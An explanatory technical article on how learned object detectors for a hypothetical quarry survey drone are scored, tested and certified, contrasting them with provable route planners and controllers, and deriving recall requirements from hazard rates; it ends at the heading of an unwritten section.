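# Testing and Verifying Learned Target Detectors

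## What a target detector computes and how its output is scored

A target detector is a program that finds objects of chosen kinds in a camera image and reports each one as a rectangle with a label and a score. The target may be a pedestrian in front of a car, a runway ahead of an aircraft or a truck below a drone. Almost all current detectors are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants are learned from labelled example images rather than set by a programmer. This makes them hard to test, because there is no written specification of what a truck looks like in pixels to check the program against. Testers have to work mostly with images, labels and statistics.

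### A survey drone

A survey drone flies over a quarry with its camera pointing straight down. The drone and all figures given for it are invented for illustration. A detector finds trucks in the images. A route planner marks the ground around each truck as blocked and runs A*, a standard search algorithm that finds the shortest path between two points on a map. A feedback controller compares the drone's measured position with the planned one many times a second and adjusts the rotors to reduce the difference. If the detector misses a truck, the planner may route the drone low over the driver's cab. If the detector mistakes a rock for a truck, the drone takes an unnecessary detour.

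The drone's detector is a single-stage convolutional network, which produces all its boxes in one pass over the image. Two-stage detectors first propose regions and then classify each one, which takes longer. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) described a single-stage detector that processed 45 images per second, and a family of "YOLO" detectors has grown from it. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, who develop a current member of the family, call it the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry (*Ultralytics YOLO26*, 2026). The drone's network has the same general layout as theirs.

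### From pixels to candidate boxes

The camera delivers frames of 1,280 by 1,280 pixels, and the network takes 640 by 640, so the first step is to halve the frame's width and height. A truck 80 pixels long becomes 40 pixels long. Each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue.

The next step is convolution, which gives this kind of network its name. A small grid of numbers, called a filter, slides across the image. At each position, the program multiplies each number in the filter by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example in which a patch of image has the rows 0 1 2, 3 4 5 and 6 7 8, and the filter has the rows 0 1 and 2 3. With the filter on the top left corner, the sum is 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19. One step to the right gives 25, and the two positions below give 37 and 43. The output is a slightly smaller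 grid with the rows 19 25 and 37 43.

A filter can pick out a feature, though the numbers in the previous example have no special meaning. The same textbook slides the two-number filter 1, −1 over a picture that is white at the sides (value 1) and black in the middle (value 0). The output is 1 where the picture changes from white to black, −1 where it changes from black to white, and 0 everywhere else. This filter detects vertical edges but not horizontal ones.

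A real layer applies many filters side by side, then applies a nonlinear function to the results. Redmon and colleagues used one that leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.1. Without a nonlinear function between layers, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single convolution. Stacking layers also increases the number of pixels that each output depends on. One output of a 2 by 2 filter depends on four pixels, and one output of a second such layer depends on nine. After dozens of layers, a single output can depend on a patch large enough to hold a truck.

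Some layers also move the filter two pixels at a time instead of one, which halves the height and width of the output. Three halvings reduce 640 by 640 to 80 by 80, a fourth gives 40 by 40, and a fifth gives 20 by 20. Jocher and colleagues take boxes from all three of these grids, since the fine one suits small objects and the coarse one large objects. The grids have 6,400, 1,600 and 400 cells, so the network outputs 8,400 candidate boxes for every image, even when the quarry is empty. Each candidate consists of four numbers for the box and one score per class. The drone's network has only one class, truck, so it outputs 42,000 numbers for an image that contains perhaps three trucks.

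What the score means depends on the training. Redmon and colleagues trained their detector to output a confidence equal to the probability that the box holds an object, multiplied by how well the box fits it, and zero where there is no object. Training only pushes the network towards this value, so there is no guarantee that eight out of ten boxes with a score of 0.8 are right.

### Where the weights come from

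The filter numbers, or weights, start out random. A training program runs the network on an image for which people have already drawn the correct boxes, computes a number (the loss) that measures how far the output is from those boxes, nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats. *Dive into Deep Learning* does this for the edge filter, using only the picture and the desired output. The error falls from 19.3 after the second round to 0.38 after the tenth, and the two weights end up at 1.05 and −0.92. These are close to the 1 and −1 a person would have written, but the only evidence that the learned filter is correct is that it did well on the example.

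A detector goes through the same procedure on a larger scale. The five sizes of YOLO26 have between 2.4 and 55.7 million weights. Their developers trained them with 150 passes through Objects365, a public collection of labelled photographs, and then 40 to 245 passes through another collection, COCO. The engineers freeze the weights when training ends, so the drone's detector does not learn in flight. It is a fixed function from images to boxes, and the same image always produces the same boxes, apart from small rounding differences between chips.

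Two details of training matter to a tester. Redmon and colleagues conceded that their loss, a sum of squared errors, does not perfectly match the score used to judge detectors, so a network can improve on one without improving on the other. Jocher and colleagues point out that training can miss very small objects. The usual method assigns an object only to grid cells whose centres lie inside its labelled box. A box under 8 pixels wide may contain no centres, and the object then contributes nothing to training. Trucks can appear this small in images taken from a high-flying drone. Jocher and colleagues' remedy is to treat any side shorter than 8 pixels as 16 pixels long for this one step.

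### From 8,400 candidates to a short list

Most candidates have scores near zero. The rest tend to come in clusters, because several neighbouring cells can each place a decent box on the same truck. Hand-written code must then shorten the list, which requires a measure of how much two boxes overlap.

That measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for identical boxes. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024), a study from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, gives an example in which one box has area 6, the other has area 9, and they share an area of 1. Together they cover 6 + 9 − 1 = 14, with the shared area counted only once, so the IoU is 1/14, or about 0.07. The code finds the shared rectangle from coordinates by taking the larger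 of the two left edges and the smaller of the two right edges, then doing the same for the other two sides.

Suppose five candidates on one of the drone's images score high enough to list. The code has already scaled their coordinates back up to the original frame's pixels.

| Box | Two opposite corners | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (200, 200) and (280, 240) | 0.90 |
| B | (208, 200) and (288, 240) | 0.75 |
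| C | (600, 400) and (680, 440) | 0.60 |
| D | (200, 220) and (280, 260) | 0.40 |
| E | (1000, 80) and (1040, 100) | 0.10 |

The first filter is the confidence threshold, which removes E when set to 0.25. The second is non-maximum suppression (NMS), which *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, 2023) describes as a loop. NMS sorts the remaining boxes by score, moves the highest-scoring box to the final list, and deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a second threshold, here 0.5. It then repeats these steps on the boxes that are left until none remain.

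Box A moves to the final list first. A and B together cover 3,520 pixels and share 2,880 of them, an IoU of 0.82, so the code deletes B. C does not overlap A, so it stays. D also stays, because its IoU with A is only 0.33. In the next rounds C and then D move to the final list. The detector therefore reports three trucks, although D is a badly placed second box on the truck that A marks. Lowering the NMS threshold to 0.3 would delete D, but it would sometimes also delete the correct box for a truck parked close beside another.

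Some recent networks don't need NMS. YOLO26 has a second output that is trained to give one box per object and returns at most 300 boxes per image. Its developers report that this output comes within 0.6 to 0.8 points of the version with NMS on their main accuracy measure. They also note that most convolutional detectors still use NMS. The drone's detector uses it too.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

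The detector's output is scored against ground truth, the boxes that human annotators draw on the test images or that a simulator supplies for artificial ones. Under the usual rule, as given in *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021), a reported box is a true positive if its IoU with a ground-truth box is above a set value, often 0.5, and a false positive if it is below. A real object without a matching box is a false negative.

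Suppose the ground truth for the image above has three trucks. Boxes A and C match two of them. Box D doesn't match any truck well enough, so it is a false positive. The third truck, half hidden under dust, is a false negative because its box, E, fell below the confidence threshold and was discarded.

Two ratios summarise such counts:

- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of real trucks that the detector finds;
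- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives), the share of reported trucks that are real.

Both are 2/3 here. The fourth count, true negatives (empty ground correctly left alone), is not useful because an image contains endlessly many places without a truck. The review *Feature Based Methods in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024) drops true negatives as meaningless for detection for this reason. Without them, testers cannot calculate a percentage of correct decisions, the natural score for a yes-or-no test, and have to state false alarms per image or per hour of flight.

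The 0.5 rule penalizes the same position error more heavily on small objects. Box B lies 8 pixels to the right of A, and on an 80 by 40 pixel truck that error still leaves an IoU of 0.82. On a 20 by 10 pixel truck, the same error reduces the IoU to 0.43. The box then fails the rule and counts as both a false positive and a miss, although a person looking at the picture would say the detector had found the truck.

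Moving the confidence threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Here is what the drone's detector might do on a test set with 100 trucks:

| Confidence threshold | Trucks found | Trucks missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 72 | 28 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 85 | 15 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 96 | 4 | 64 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

All three rows use the same weights. Which row is best depends on the consequences of misses and false alarms for the drone and the quarry. If a miss endangers a driver and a false alarm uses thirty seconds of battery, the bottom row looks attractive, unless falsely detected trucks block so much of the map that A* finds no route.

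### Average precision

Researchers compare detectors using average precision (AP), a single number that does not depend on the choice of threshold. AP is roughly the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold moves from high to low.

In a small example, a detector reports five boxes for four trucks. In order of falling confidence, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. After two boxes, recall is 0.5 and precision is 1. After four, both are 0.75. The detector never finds the fourth truck, so precision counts as zero beyond a recall of 0.75. The older scoring rule, from the PASCAL VOC benchmark, samples the precision-recall curve at 11 evenly spaced values of recall and uses the best precision at that recall or higher. That gives 1 six times, 0.75 twice and 0 three times, for an average of 0.68. COCO's rule samples the curve at 101 points and gives 0.69.

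As Terven and Cordova-Esparza describe it, COCO repeats the calculation for ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and averages the results over those thresholds and 80 kinds of object. YOLO26's developers report that their biggest model scores 57.5 out of 100 under this full rule and 75.0 when an IoU of 0.5 is enough. Under the full rule, it scores 73.3 on large objects but only 41.8 on small ones. The small-object score is probably the most relevant for a drone that photographs trucks from high up, but it is usually missing from headline results.

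Published scores also come from settings that nobody would use in flight. AP is calculated from low-confidence predictions as well as high-confidence ones, so accuracy runs keep nearly all of them. For this reason, *Benchmarking Vendor-Guided Optimizations on Edge NPUs* (2026), a study of detectors on small accelerator chips, uses lower confidence thresholds when it measures accuracy than when it measures speed. *GTR* (2026), a paper on efficient networks for detection and similar tasks, lowers the confidence threshold to 0.001 even for its timing runs on YOLO models, with an NMS threshold of 0.7 and up to 300 boxes per image. AP is a reasonable way to choose between two networks, but whoever approves the drone needs recall and precision at the threshold it will use in flight.

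### Some words from software testing

The terms used in testing ordinary software also apply to detectors. A unit test checks one small piece of code in isolation, for example that the IoU function returns 1/14 for the boxes of area 6 and 9 above. A functional test runs a whole component and uses only its inputs and outputs to check that it does what it is supposed to do, for example that the detector returns three well-placed boxes for a quarry image with three trucks.

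Verification checks whether the product meets its written requirements, such as a requirement that the detector find at least 95% of trucks longer than 20 pixels in daylight. Validation checks whether the product does its job in real use. A drone could meet that requirement and still be unsafe, because the quarry also works at night. Machine-learning engineers use "validation" differently. Their "validation set" is a batch of labelled images kept out of training and used to compare versions of a network, and a good result on it does not show that the product does its job in real use.

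A test oracle is a way to determine whether an output is right. For the IoU function, the oracle is arithmetic. For the planner, it can be a slow program that tries every route on a small map and confirms that A* found the one with the lowest total weight. For the truck detector, it is usually a person who drew a box on the picture beforehand.

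## Why a route planner can be proved correct and a detector cannot

Engineers can state exactly what a correct output is for two of the drone's three programs. The route planner should return the path with the lowest total cost on the map it receives. The feedback controller should make the position error shrink towards zero. Both requirements are about numbers, so an engineer can prove that an algorithm satisfies them for every input, including inputs that nobody will test. The detector should report the trucks in the picture, but nobody has managed to state that requirement mathematically.

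### The proof for the planner

A* works on a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links, each with a cost. For the drone, the nodes are the cells of its map, and a link's cost is its length. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) introduced the algorithm and proved that it returns a path with the lowest total cost. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael wrote that earlier methods tended either to guarantee the best path with little concern for computing time or to use knowledge of the problem to run faster without a guarantee.

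The algorithm keeps a list of open nodes, which it has reached but not yet explored. It ranks each open node n by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate, called a heuristic, of the cost still to come between n and the goal. The estimate may be too low but never too high. Straight-line distance satisfies this rule, because no route is shorter than a straight line. The search then runs as follows:

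1. Put the start on the open list.
2. Take the open node with the lowest f.
3. If that node is the goal, stop and return the path to it.
4. Otherwise, close the node and work out f for every node it links to. Open the new ones, and reopen any closed node that now has a cheaper path. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the drone can reach the goal through waypoint P, by a route of length 4 + 5 = 9, or through waypoint Q, by a route of length 3 + 8 = 11. Both waypoints are 4 from the goal in a straight line. A* ranks each waypoint by f, the distance traveled to it plus the estimated distance left, so P has f = 4 + 4 = 8 and Q has f = 3 + 4 = 7. It explores Q first and finds the route of length 11. Since P's f of 8 is less than 11, A* explores P next, finds the route of length 9, and returns it. If the estimate at P had been 8, which is too high, P would have had an f of 12, and A* would have returned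 the route of length 11.

The proof shows that this works on any graph. Let C be the cost of a cheapest path, and let P be one such path. The start has a g of 0, which is correct, meaning the lowest possible. Once A* has closed the start, some node is the furthest along P that A* has closed with the correct g. When A* explored that node, it also computed g for the next node on P, and that g is correct too because P is a cheapest path. The next node cannot be closed, or it would have been the furthest one, so it is open. Until A* stops, the open list therefore always contains a node on P with the correct g.

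That node's h is no greater than the true remaining cost, so its f is no greater than C. Now suppose A* is about to return a path to the goal that costs more than C. Nothing remains to be estimated at the goal, so its f equals the cost of that path, which is more than C. But a node with an f of at most C is on the list, and step 2 takes the node with the lowest f, so A* would have taken that node instead of the goal.

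The proof must also show that the search ends. Hart and colleagues require every link to be at least some fixed length above zero. If the shortest route is 900 metres long and every link is at least 10 metres, a node more than 90 links from the start is more than 900 metres away, so A* never explores it. Only a finite number of paths have 90 links or fewer, so A* can reopen each node only a finite number of times.

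Nothing in this argument depends on the quarry. It covers every map the drone will ever receive, as long as a route exists.

### The proof for the controller

Let x(k) be the drone's position error in metres at time step k, and u(k) the correction that the controller orders. Suppose the drone behaves according to

x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + 0.5u(k)

Without any correction, the error grows by 10% per step. The controller sets u(k) = −x(k), which gives

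x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) − 0.5x(k) = 0.6x(k)

Each step multiplies the error by 0.6. An error of 10 metres becomes 6 metres, then 3.6, and after ten steps it is about 6 centimetres. The same algebra covers every starting error. If the correction is −K times the error, the factor is 1.1 − 0.5K. The error shrinks towards zero exactly when this factor is between −1 and 1, so the designer can choose any K between 0.2 and 4.2. A real drone has errors in position, speed and tilt that affect one another, so engineers apply the same principle using matrices.

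### How engineers test the code

These proofs are about algorithms, but a programmer can still make a typing mistake when coding them. Aviation therefore has a standard for airborne software, DO-178C. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as an acceptable way, though not the only way, to show compliance with the rules. A safety assessment first gives the software a design assurance level (DAL), from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would not affect safety.

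The tests start from written requirements. One might be "The planner shall block every cell whose centre lies within 15 metres of a reported truck." The engineers record which lines of code implement this requirement and which tests check it. Good tests check the boundaries, in this case cells at 14.9, 15.0 and 15.1 metres, because programmers easily write "less than" where they mean "at most". The search also has boundary cases, such as a goal surrounded by blocked cells, two routes of equal cost, or a start that is already the goal. Hart and colleagues leave the last case out of their proof as trivial, but it is a good place to look for bugs.

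Tests written from requirements can miss code that no requirement asked for. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain that such code may contain unintended functions, and that for this reason engineers also measure how much of the program's structure the tests have exercised. They wrote about the previous edition, DO-178B, but DO-178C keeps the same three measures:

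| Measure | What the tests must achieve | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Every statement runs at least once | A, B, C |
| Decision coverage | Every decision comes out both true and false | A, B |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Every condition in a decision changes the outcome by itself | A |

Statement coverage is weak. Hayhurst and colleagues give a two-line program as an example. The first line divides z by x if x is above 1 and y is 0. The second adds 1 to z if z is 2 or y is above 1. A single test with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4 runs every statement and gives 3, but it would also give 3 if the programmer had mistakenly typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line.

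MC/DC catches this kind of mistake. Suppose the drone may enter a cell if there is no truck within 15 metres or the operator has approved the flight, and the wind is also below the limit. Three conditions have eight combinations. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, show that four tests are enough for a decision of this form:

| Test | No truck nearby | Operator approves | Wind below limit | Drone may enter |
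|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | no |
| 2 | true | false | true | yes |
| 3 | false | false | true | no |
| 4 | false | true | true | yes |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in whether a truck is nearby, tests 3 and 4 only in whether the operator has approved, and tests 1 and 4 only in the wind. The outcome changes within each pair. Tests 1 and 2 alone would cover both values of every condition and of the decision itself, but they would still pass if the programmer had forgotten the operator's approval, an error that test 4 exposes.

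In general, MC/DC needs at least one more test than there are conditions, so ten conditions can take as few as 11 tests instead of 1,024. NASA requires full MC/DC for all its safety-critical software, and its *Code Coverage for Safety Critical Software* allows exceptions only with a written reason and formal approval.

### Trying the same steps on the detector

A detector can have a sensible top-level requirement, such as finding 95% of trucks longer than 20 pixels in daylight. But to prove that the detector meets it, an engineer would have to specify which arrays of pixel values show a truck, whereas the planner's "within 15 metres" only requires comparing two numbers. A description such as "a bright rectangle with a darker cab at one end" excludes dark trucks and trucks half hidden under dust, and it includes shipping containers. An image of 640 by 640 pixels has 1,228,800 colour values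 with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has almost three million digits. No known formula separates the images with trucks from those without.

Engineers use labelled examples, instead of written requirements, to define what a detector should do. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intended behaviour emerges from training and not from "shall" statements. The labels give the right answer for a few thousand or a few million images, but not for any others. The detector can't be proved correct because no statement defines correct behaviour for every possible image.

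Coverage fails for a different reason. The code that runs a neural network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add in the same way for every image. Even the branch that treats positive and negative values differently goes both ways thousands of times on almost any image. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a single test case can reach 100% structural coverage. The confidence threshold and NMS code needs only a few more. The drone's engineers could therefore photograph an empty car park, run the network on it once and truthfully report full statement coverage of the network's code. They would get the same figure from an untrained network with random weights.

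The underlying reason, according to Sun and colleagues, is that a network's control flow does not represent what it has learned. Much of the behaviour of ordinary software depends on its branches, whereas much of a detector's depends on its weights, which no coverage measure in DO-178C covers. Researchers have proposed network coverage measures that count activated units instead of executed lines.

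Tracing also fails for the detector. A reviewer who finds the number 15 in the planner's code can look up the requirement it comes from, and a 16 in its place would be an obvious error. The detector has millions of weights. If one of them is 0.031, no requirement explains why it isn't 0.029, and nobody can point to the weights that deal with dusty trucks. This matters because engineers use tracing to find functions that nobody asked for. Suppose most trucks in the training images stand at the end of fresh tyre tracks. The network may have learned to look for tracks, and it will still do well on test images from the same quarry. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) notes that, for networks in general, test results alone do not readily separate one that has learned something general from one that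 relies on an accidental pattern.

Valentin and colleagues tried to recover some of what tracing would provide. They trained a network to locate the corners of a runway in images of landing approaches, then broke its internal values down into 512 recurring patterns. If a pattern behaved the same way across images from two flight simulators and two satellite sources, they classed it as content, such as runway edges, and otherwise as style, such as haze or colour. The network's final step put almost all its weight on content. This is useful evidence that the network relies on the runway, but much weaker than tracing would provide, because a pattern could be the same in all four sources only because of how people make such images. Valentin and colleagues call their test a necessary condition and consider a full account of a deep network out of reach for now.

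A passed test of a planner also supports conclusions about similar cases. If the planner correctly blocks a cell 10 metres from a truck, a tester can be fairly sure about a cell at 11 metres, because the program runs the same comparison. A tester can't assume this of a detector, because two images that look identical to a person can lead a network to contradictory decisions. Sun and colleagues describe such pairs, which are known as adversarial examples.

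A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. A truck of 40 by 20 pixels has 2,400 colour values, which the program scales to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the detector multiplies each value by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, adds the results to get a sum s, and converts s to a score with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If every value is shifted by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the sum, nobody would notice the change in the image, but the sum falls by 2,400 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 2.4. If the sum was 1.2 before, it is now −1.2, and the score drops from 0.77 to 0.23. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detector no longer lists the truck. Random noise of the same size would typically move the sum by only about 0.05, since most of the shifts cancel out. So a detector can pass many tests with noisy images even if a tiny, well-chosen change to any of those images would make it fail.

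Retraining also makes a detector harder to verify. If the quarry wants a blocked radius of 20 metres instead of 15, a programmer changes one number in the planner, and a reviewer can list every part of the program that uses it. If the quarry buys yellow trucks that the detector misses, the engineers add pictures of yellow trucks and train it again. Training adjusts all the weights, and each filter slides across the whole of every image, so the change can affect any output. A tester who looks only at recall may not notice that the new version misses trucks the old one found. Suppose the old version found 95 of 100 test trucks and the new one finds 96. The new version may have gained four of the five that the old one missed and lost three that it used to find.

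### What the standards bodies concluded

Aviation's standards bodies have acknowledged most of these problems. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), also issued by its European counterpart EUROCAE as ER-022, is a 61-page "statement of concerns" on whether the existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems suit machine learning. As Bezzecchi and colleagues report, it concluded that traditional methods are not enough on their own. Besides the lack of explicit requirements and tracing, it raises the following concerns:

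- The network is only as good as its training data, and gaps in the data can lead to behaviour that nobody intended.
- Conventional checks are less likely to predict or detect such behaviour.
- Designers and users may be unable to explain why the network gave a particular output.
- The network's uncertain outputs feed into conventional systems that are deterministic.

The drone has this last problem. Its detector may give a box a score of 0.6, but the planner must either block a cell or leave it open. Someone has to pick a threshold, and after it is applied, the planner no longer takes the detector's uncertainty into account.

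The car industry came to a similar view. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) drew on a research review and a series of workshops with Swedish automotive experts. It concluded that ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, largely conflicts with the nature of deep networks because it relies on techniques such as source-code review and exhaustive coverage testing. Both documents record expert judgement, not trials in which a standard was applied to a network and failed. But anyone can check the reasoning, and one image is enough to confirm the point about coverage. The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee has since been drafting a new standard for learned components.

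### Is the contrast fair?

The planner's proof guarantees less than the comparison so far suggests. It holds for the map the planner receives, and the detector supplies part of that map. If the detector misses a truck, A* may return a lowest-weight route that runs through it, and the theorem will still be true. "Lowest-weight path on this map" has an exact definition, which "safe route through this quarry" and "truck" both lack.

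The proof also depends on what the planner minimises. Suppose the engineers minimise battery use instead of distance, and a metre flown with a tailwind uses only half a unit. A straight-line estimate of one unit per metre is then sometimes too high, so the proof no longer applies and A* may return a suboptimal route without warning.

The code must also implement the algorithm correctly. Step 4 reopens a closed node when the search finds a lower-cost path to it, and a programmer might leave this out to save time. Suppose the drone can reach waypoint N directly at a cost of 3, or through waypoint M at a cost of 1 + 1 = 2, and the goal is another 3 beyond N. The estimates of the remaining cost are 4 at M and 0 at N, neither of which is too high. A* explores N by the direct path first, then finds the lower-cost path through M. The correct program reopens N and returns a route with a cost of 5,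 while the program without this step returns one with a cost of 6.

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, in *Correction to "A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths"* (1972), point out that the shortcut is safe when the estimate is consistent, meaning that it never falls by more than the cost of the link between two nodes. Straight-line distance is consistent on a map with costs in metres, so the faulty program would pass every test until someone installed a more sophisticated, inconsistent estimate. The correction came about because a reader, Ron Colman, noticed that another of their proofs did not need one of its assumptions. Readers can check a published proof line by line like this, but nobody can check a trained network's weights that way.

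The controller's proof depends on the number 0.5, which describes how strongly the drone responds to a correction. If a damaged rotor reduces it to 0.05, the factor becomes 1.05 and the error grows. The equation also sets no limit on the correction. If the motors can deliver no more than 2 units, an error below 10 metres still shrinks, but an error of 12 metres becomes 13.2 − 1 = 12.2 at the next step and keeps growing.

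Testing conventional code has limits too. Valentin and colleagues note that DO-178C treats testing as only one part of verification, since testing alone cannot show that a program has no errors. Hayhurst and colleagues concede that nobody has found an objective measure of software quality, and that engineers rely on structural coverage partly for this reason. But aviation has a safety record, and there is no comparable record for detectors in aircraft. The target for large passenger aircraft is at most one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours, and Valentin and colleagues put actual fatal accident rates within a factor of 10 to 100 of that.

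The difficulty comes partly from the task, not only from the use of a neural network. If an engineer wrote a truck finder by hand, with rules about edges, lengths and colours, every line would trace to a requirement and MC/DC would work as usual. But there would still be no proof that it finds trucks, because the requirements would only be the engineer's best guess at what trucks look like. Some neural networks, by contrast, do a job that has an exact definition. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins Aerospace function that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots and uses a small neural network in place of a slow algorithm. Testers can check a network like that by running the slow algorithm on any input and comparing the results. The drone's detector has both problems, because its task has no exact definition and its program has no readable parts.

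A trained detector is predictable in the everyday sense, because its weights are fixed and every multiplication it performs can be inspected. Some properties of networks can also be proved, for example that no brightness change within a stated limit alters the output for one particular image. Such a proof does not establish that the output is correct, because a person must still look at the image to determine that.

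Engineers can also use the planner's proof to work out what they need from the detector. The planner blocks everything within 15 metres of a reported truck, so if each reported position is at most 3 metres off, the route is guaranteed to stay at least 12 metres from every reported truck. The guarantee does not cover trucks the detector misses. A missed truck therefore matters far more for this drone than a slightly misplaced box, although average precision penalises both.

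## Setting requirements and working out how many test images they demand

A missed truck is the detector error most likely to hurt someone at the quarry, so the requirement for the detector should start with that error. Engineers decide how often a hazard (a situation that can cause harm) may occur, then work out how often each component may fail.

### From a hazard to a failure rate

Suppose the quarry accepts at most one low pass over an occupied cab in 20,000 flights. The drone comes near five trucks on an average flight. Its laser rangefinder makes it climb when anything is less than 10 metres below, but fails in one case in 1,000. If the detector misses one truck in 100, the expected number of low passes per flight is 5 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000 flights. The detector therefore needs a recall of at least 0.99. Without the rangefinder, it could miss only one truck in 100,000.

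The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure would cause, which in turn depends on the rest of the system. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean, grades the failures of a camera system that looks for other aircraft. If the system advises a pilot and announces its own failure, the grade is minor. If it fails silently while another aircraft is on a collision course, the grade rises to hazardous. On an aircraft that flies itself, the same silent failure is graded catastrophic.

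Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, worked through the whole calculation for a system that detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the pilots. Because the pilots are also looking for signs, a faulty warning counts as minor and is allowed once per 1,000 flight hours. Pai divided this allowance among the components using a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a hazard. The sign detection is allowed to fail in 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations.

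One missed image does not make the detection fail. The program collects the results for 12 images and reports a sign if the network found it in at least six, so it fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, then

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. With p = 0.1, the result is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the allowed 2 × 10⁻⁴. It reaches that limit when p is about 0.124. Pai therefore requires a recall of at least 0.9 per image. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which Pai concedes makes the requirements too optimistic.

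### A requirement that a detector can fail

"The detector shall reliably recognise trucks" is not a testable requirement, because it doesn't define which trucks or how often. A testable version for the drone has eight parts:

| Part | Value for the drone | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Object class | Trucks, loaded or empty, at least half visible; no diggers or trailers | Prevents arguments about diggers after the test |
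| Apparent size | At least 20 pixels long in the network's input | Small objects are much harder to find |
| Conditions | The operational design domain, described below | Recall in sunshine does not predict recall in fog |
| Box quality | IoU of at least 0.5 with the ground truth | Decides when a box counts as a hit |
| Recall | At least 0.99 | Comes from the hazard calculation |
| False alarms | Fewer than one per flight hour | Stops a detector from passing by reporting everything |
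| Confidence threshold | 0.25, as in flight | Another threshold would give another recall |
| Confidence level of the test | 95% | Limits the chance that a bad detector passes by luck |

The size limit also sets a maximum flying height. An 8-metre truck that is 40 pixels long from 60 metres up is only 20 pixels long from 120 metres up, so the drone can't rely on the requirement when it flies higher than 120 metres.

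The requirement should limit false alarms per unit of time, because the quarry's staff deal with them flight by flight. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), an example safety argument for a car that brakes for pedestrians, sets its limit per image instead. At ten images per second, one false alarm per 1,000 images means 36 per hour. The same rock can trigger the detector in fifty consecutive images, so the requirement should state that consecutive false boxes in the same place count as one alarm.

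The IoU limit needs its own justification. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) points out that, under certain assumptions about the planner, IoU has no direct correlation with safety. The drone's planner, for example, can tolerate a position error of 3 metres. A box 1.4 metres to the side of a truck 8 metres long and 4 metres wide has an IoU of 0.48, so it fails although it is safe. A box 5 metres too far forward on a truck 16 metres long has an IoU of 0.52, so it passes although the error is too large. A limit in metres would suit this planner better.

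Other systems need the box to cover the whole object. *USC* (2022), a study of detectors for self-driving cars, makes this its basic safety requirement so that the car never treats an obstacle as further away than it is. It also notes that a detector could meet the requirement by placing every box right in front of the car, which would make the car safe but useless. A coverage requirement therefore also needs a limit on wrong or oversized boxes.

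A requirement such as "average precision of at least 0.95" is testable, but it doesn't limit the hazard, because nobody can convert a score averaged over many thresholds into missed trucks per flight. A high score can also hide errors that matter to the software that uses the detector's output. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, tested a YOLOv5 runway detector that scored 96.88 out of 100. The next program in their landing system crops the image to the detector's box and looks for the runway's four corners, so the box should enclose the whole runway. When they counted only boxes that enclosed it completely, the score fell to 0.77 out of 100, because most boxes overlapped the runway well but cut off a small part of it.

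Plain recall also has a weakness, because it counts every truck equally. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) proposes weighting each object by how dangerous it is. Suppose one truck on the drone's route has a weight of 10 and nine distant trucks have a weight of 1 each. A detector that misses only the truck on the route has a recall of 0.9 but a weighted recall of 9/19, or about 0.47. The weights are a matter of judgement, so engineers should fix them before they see the results.

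### The operational design domain

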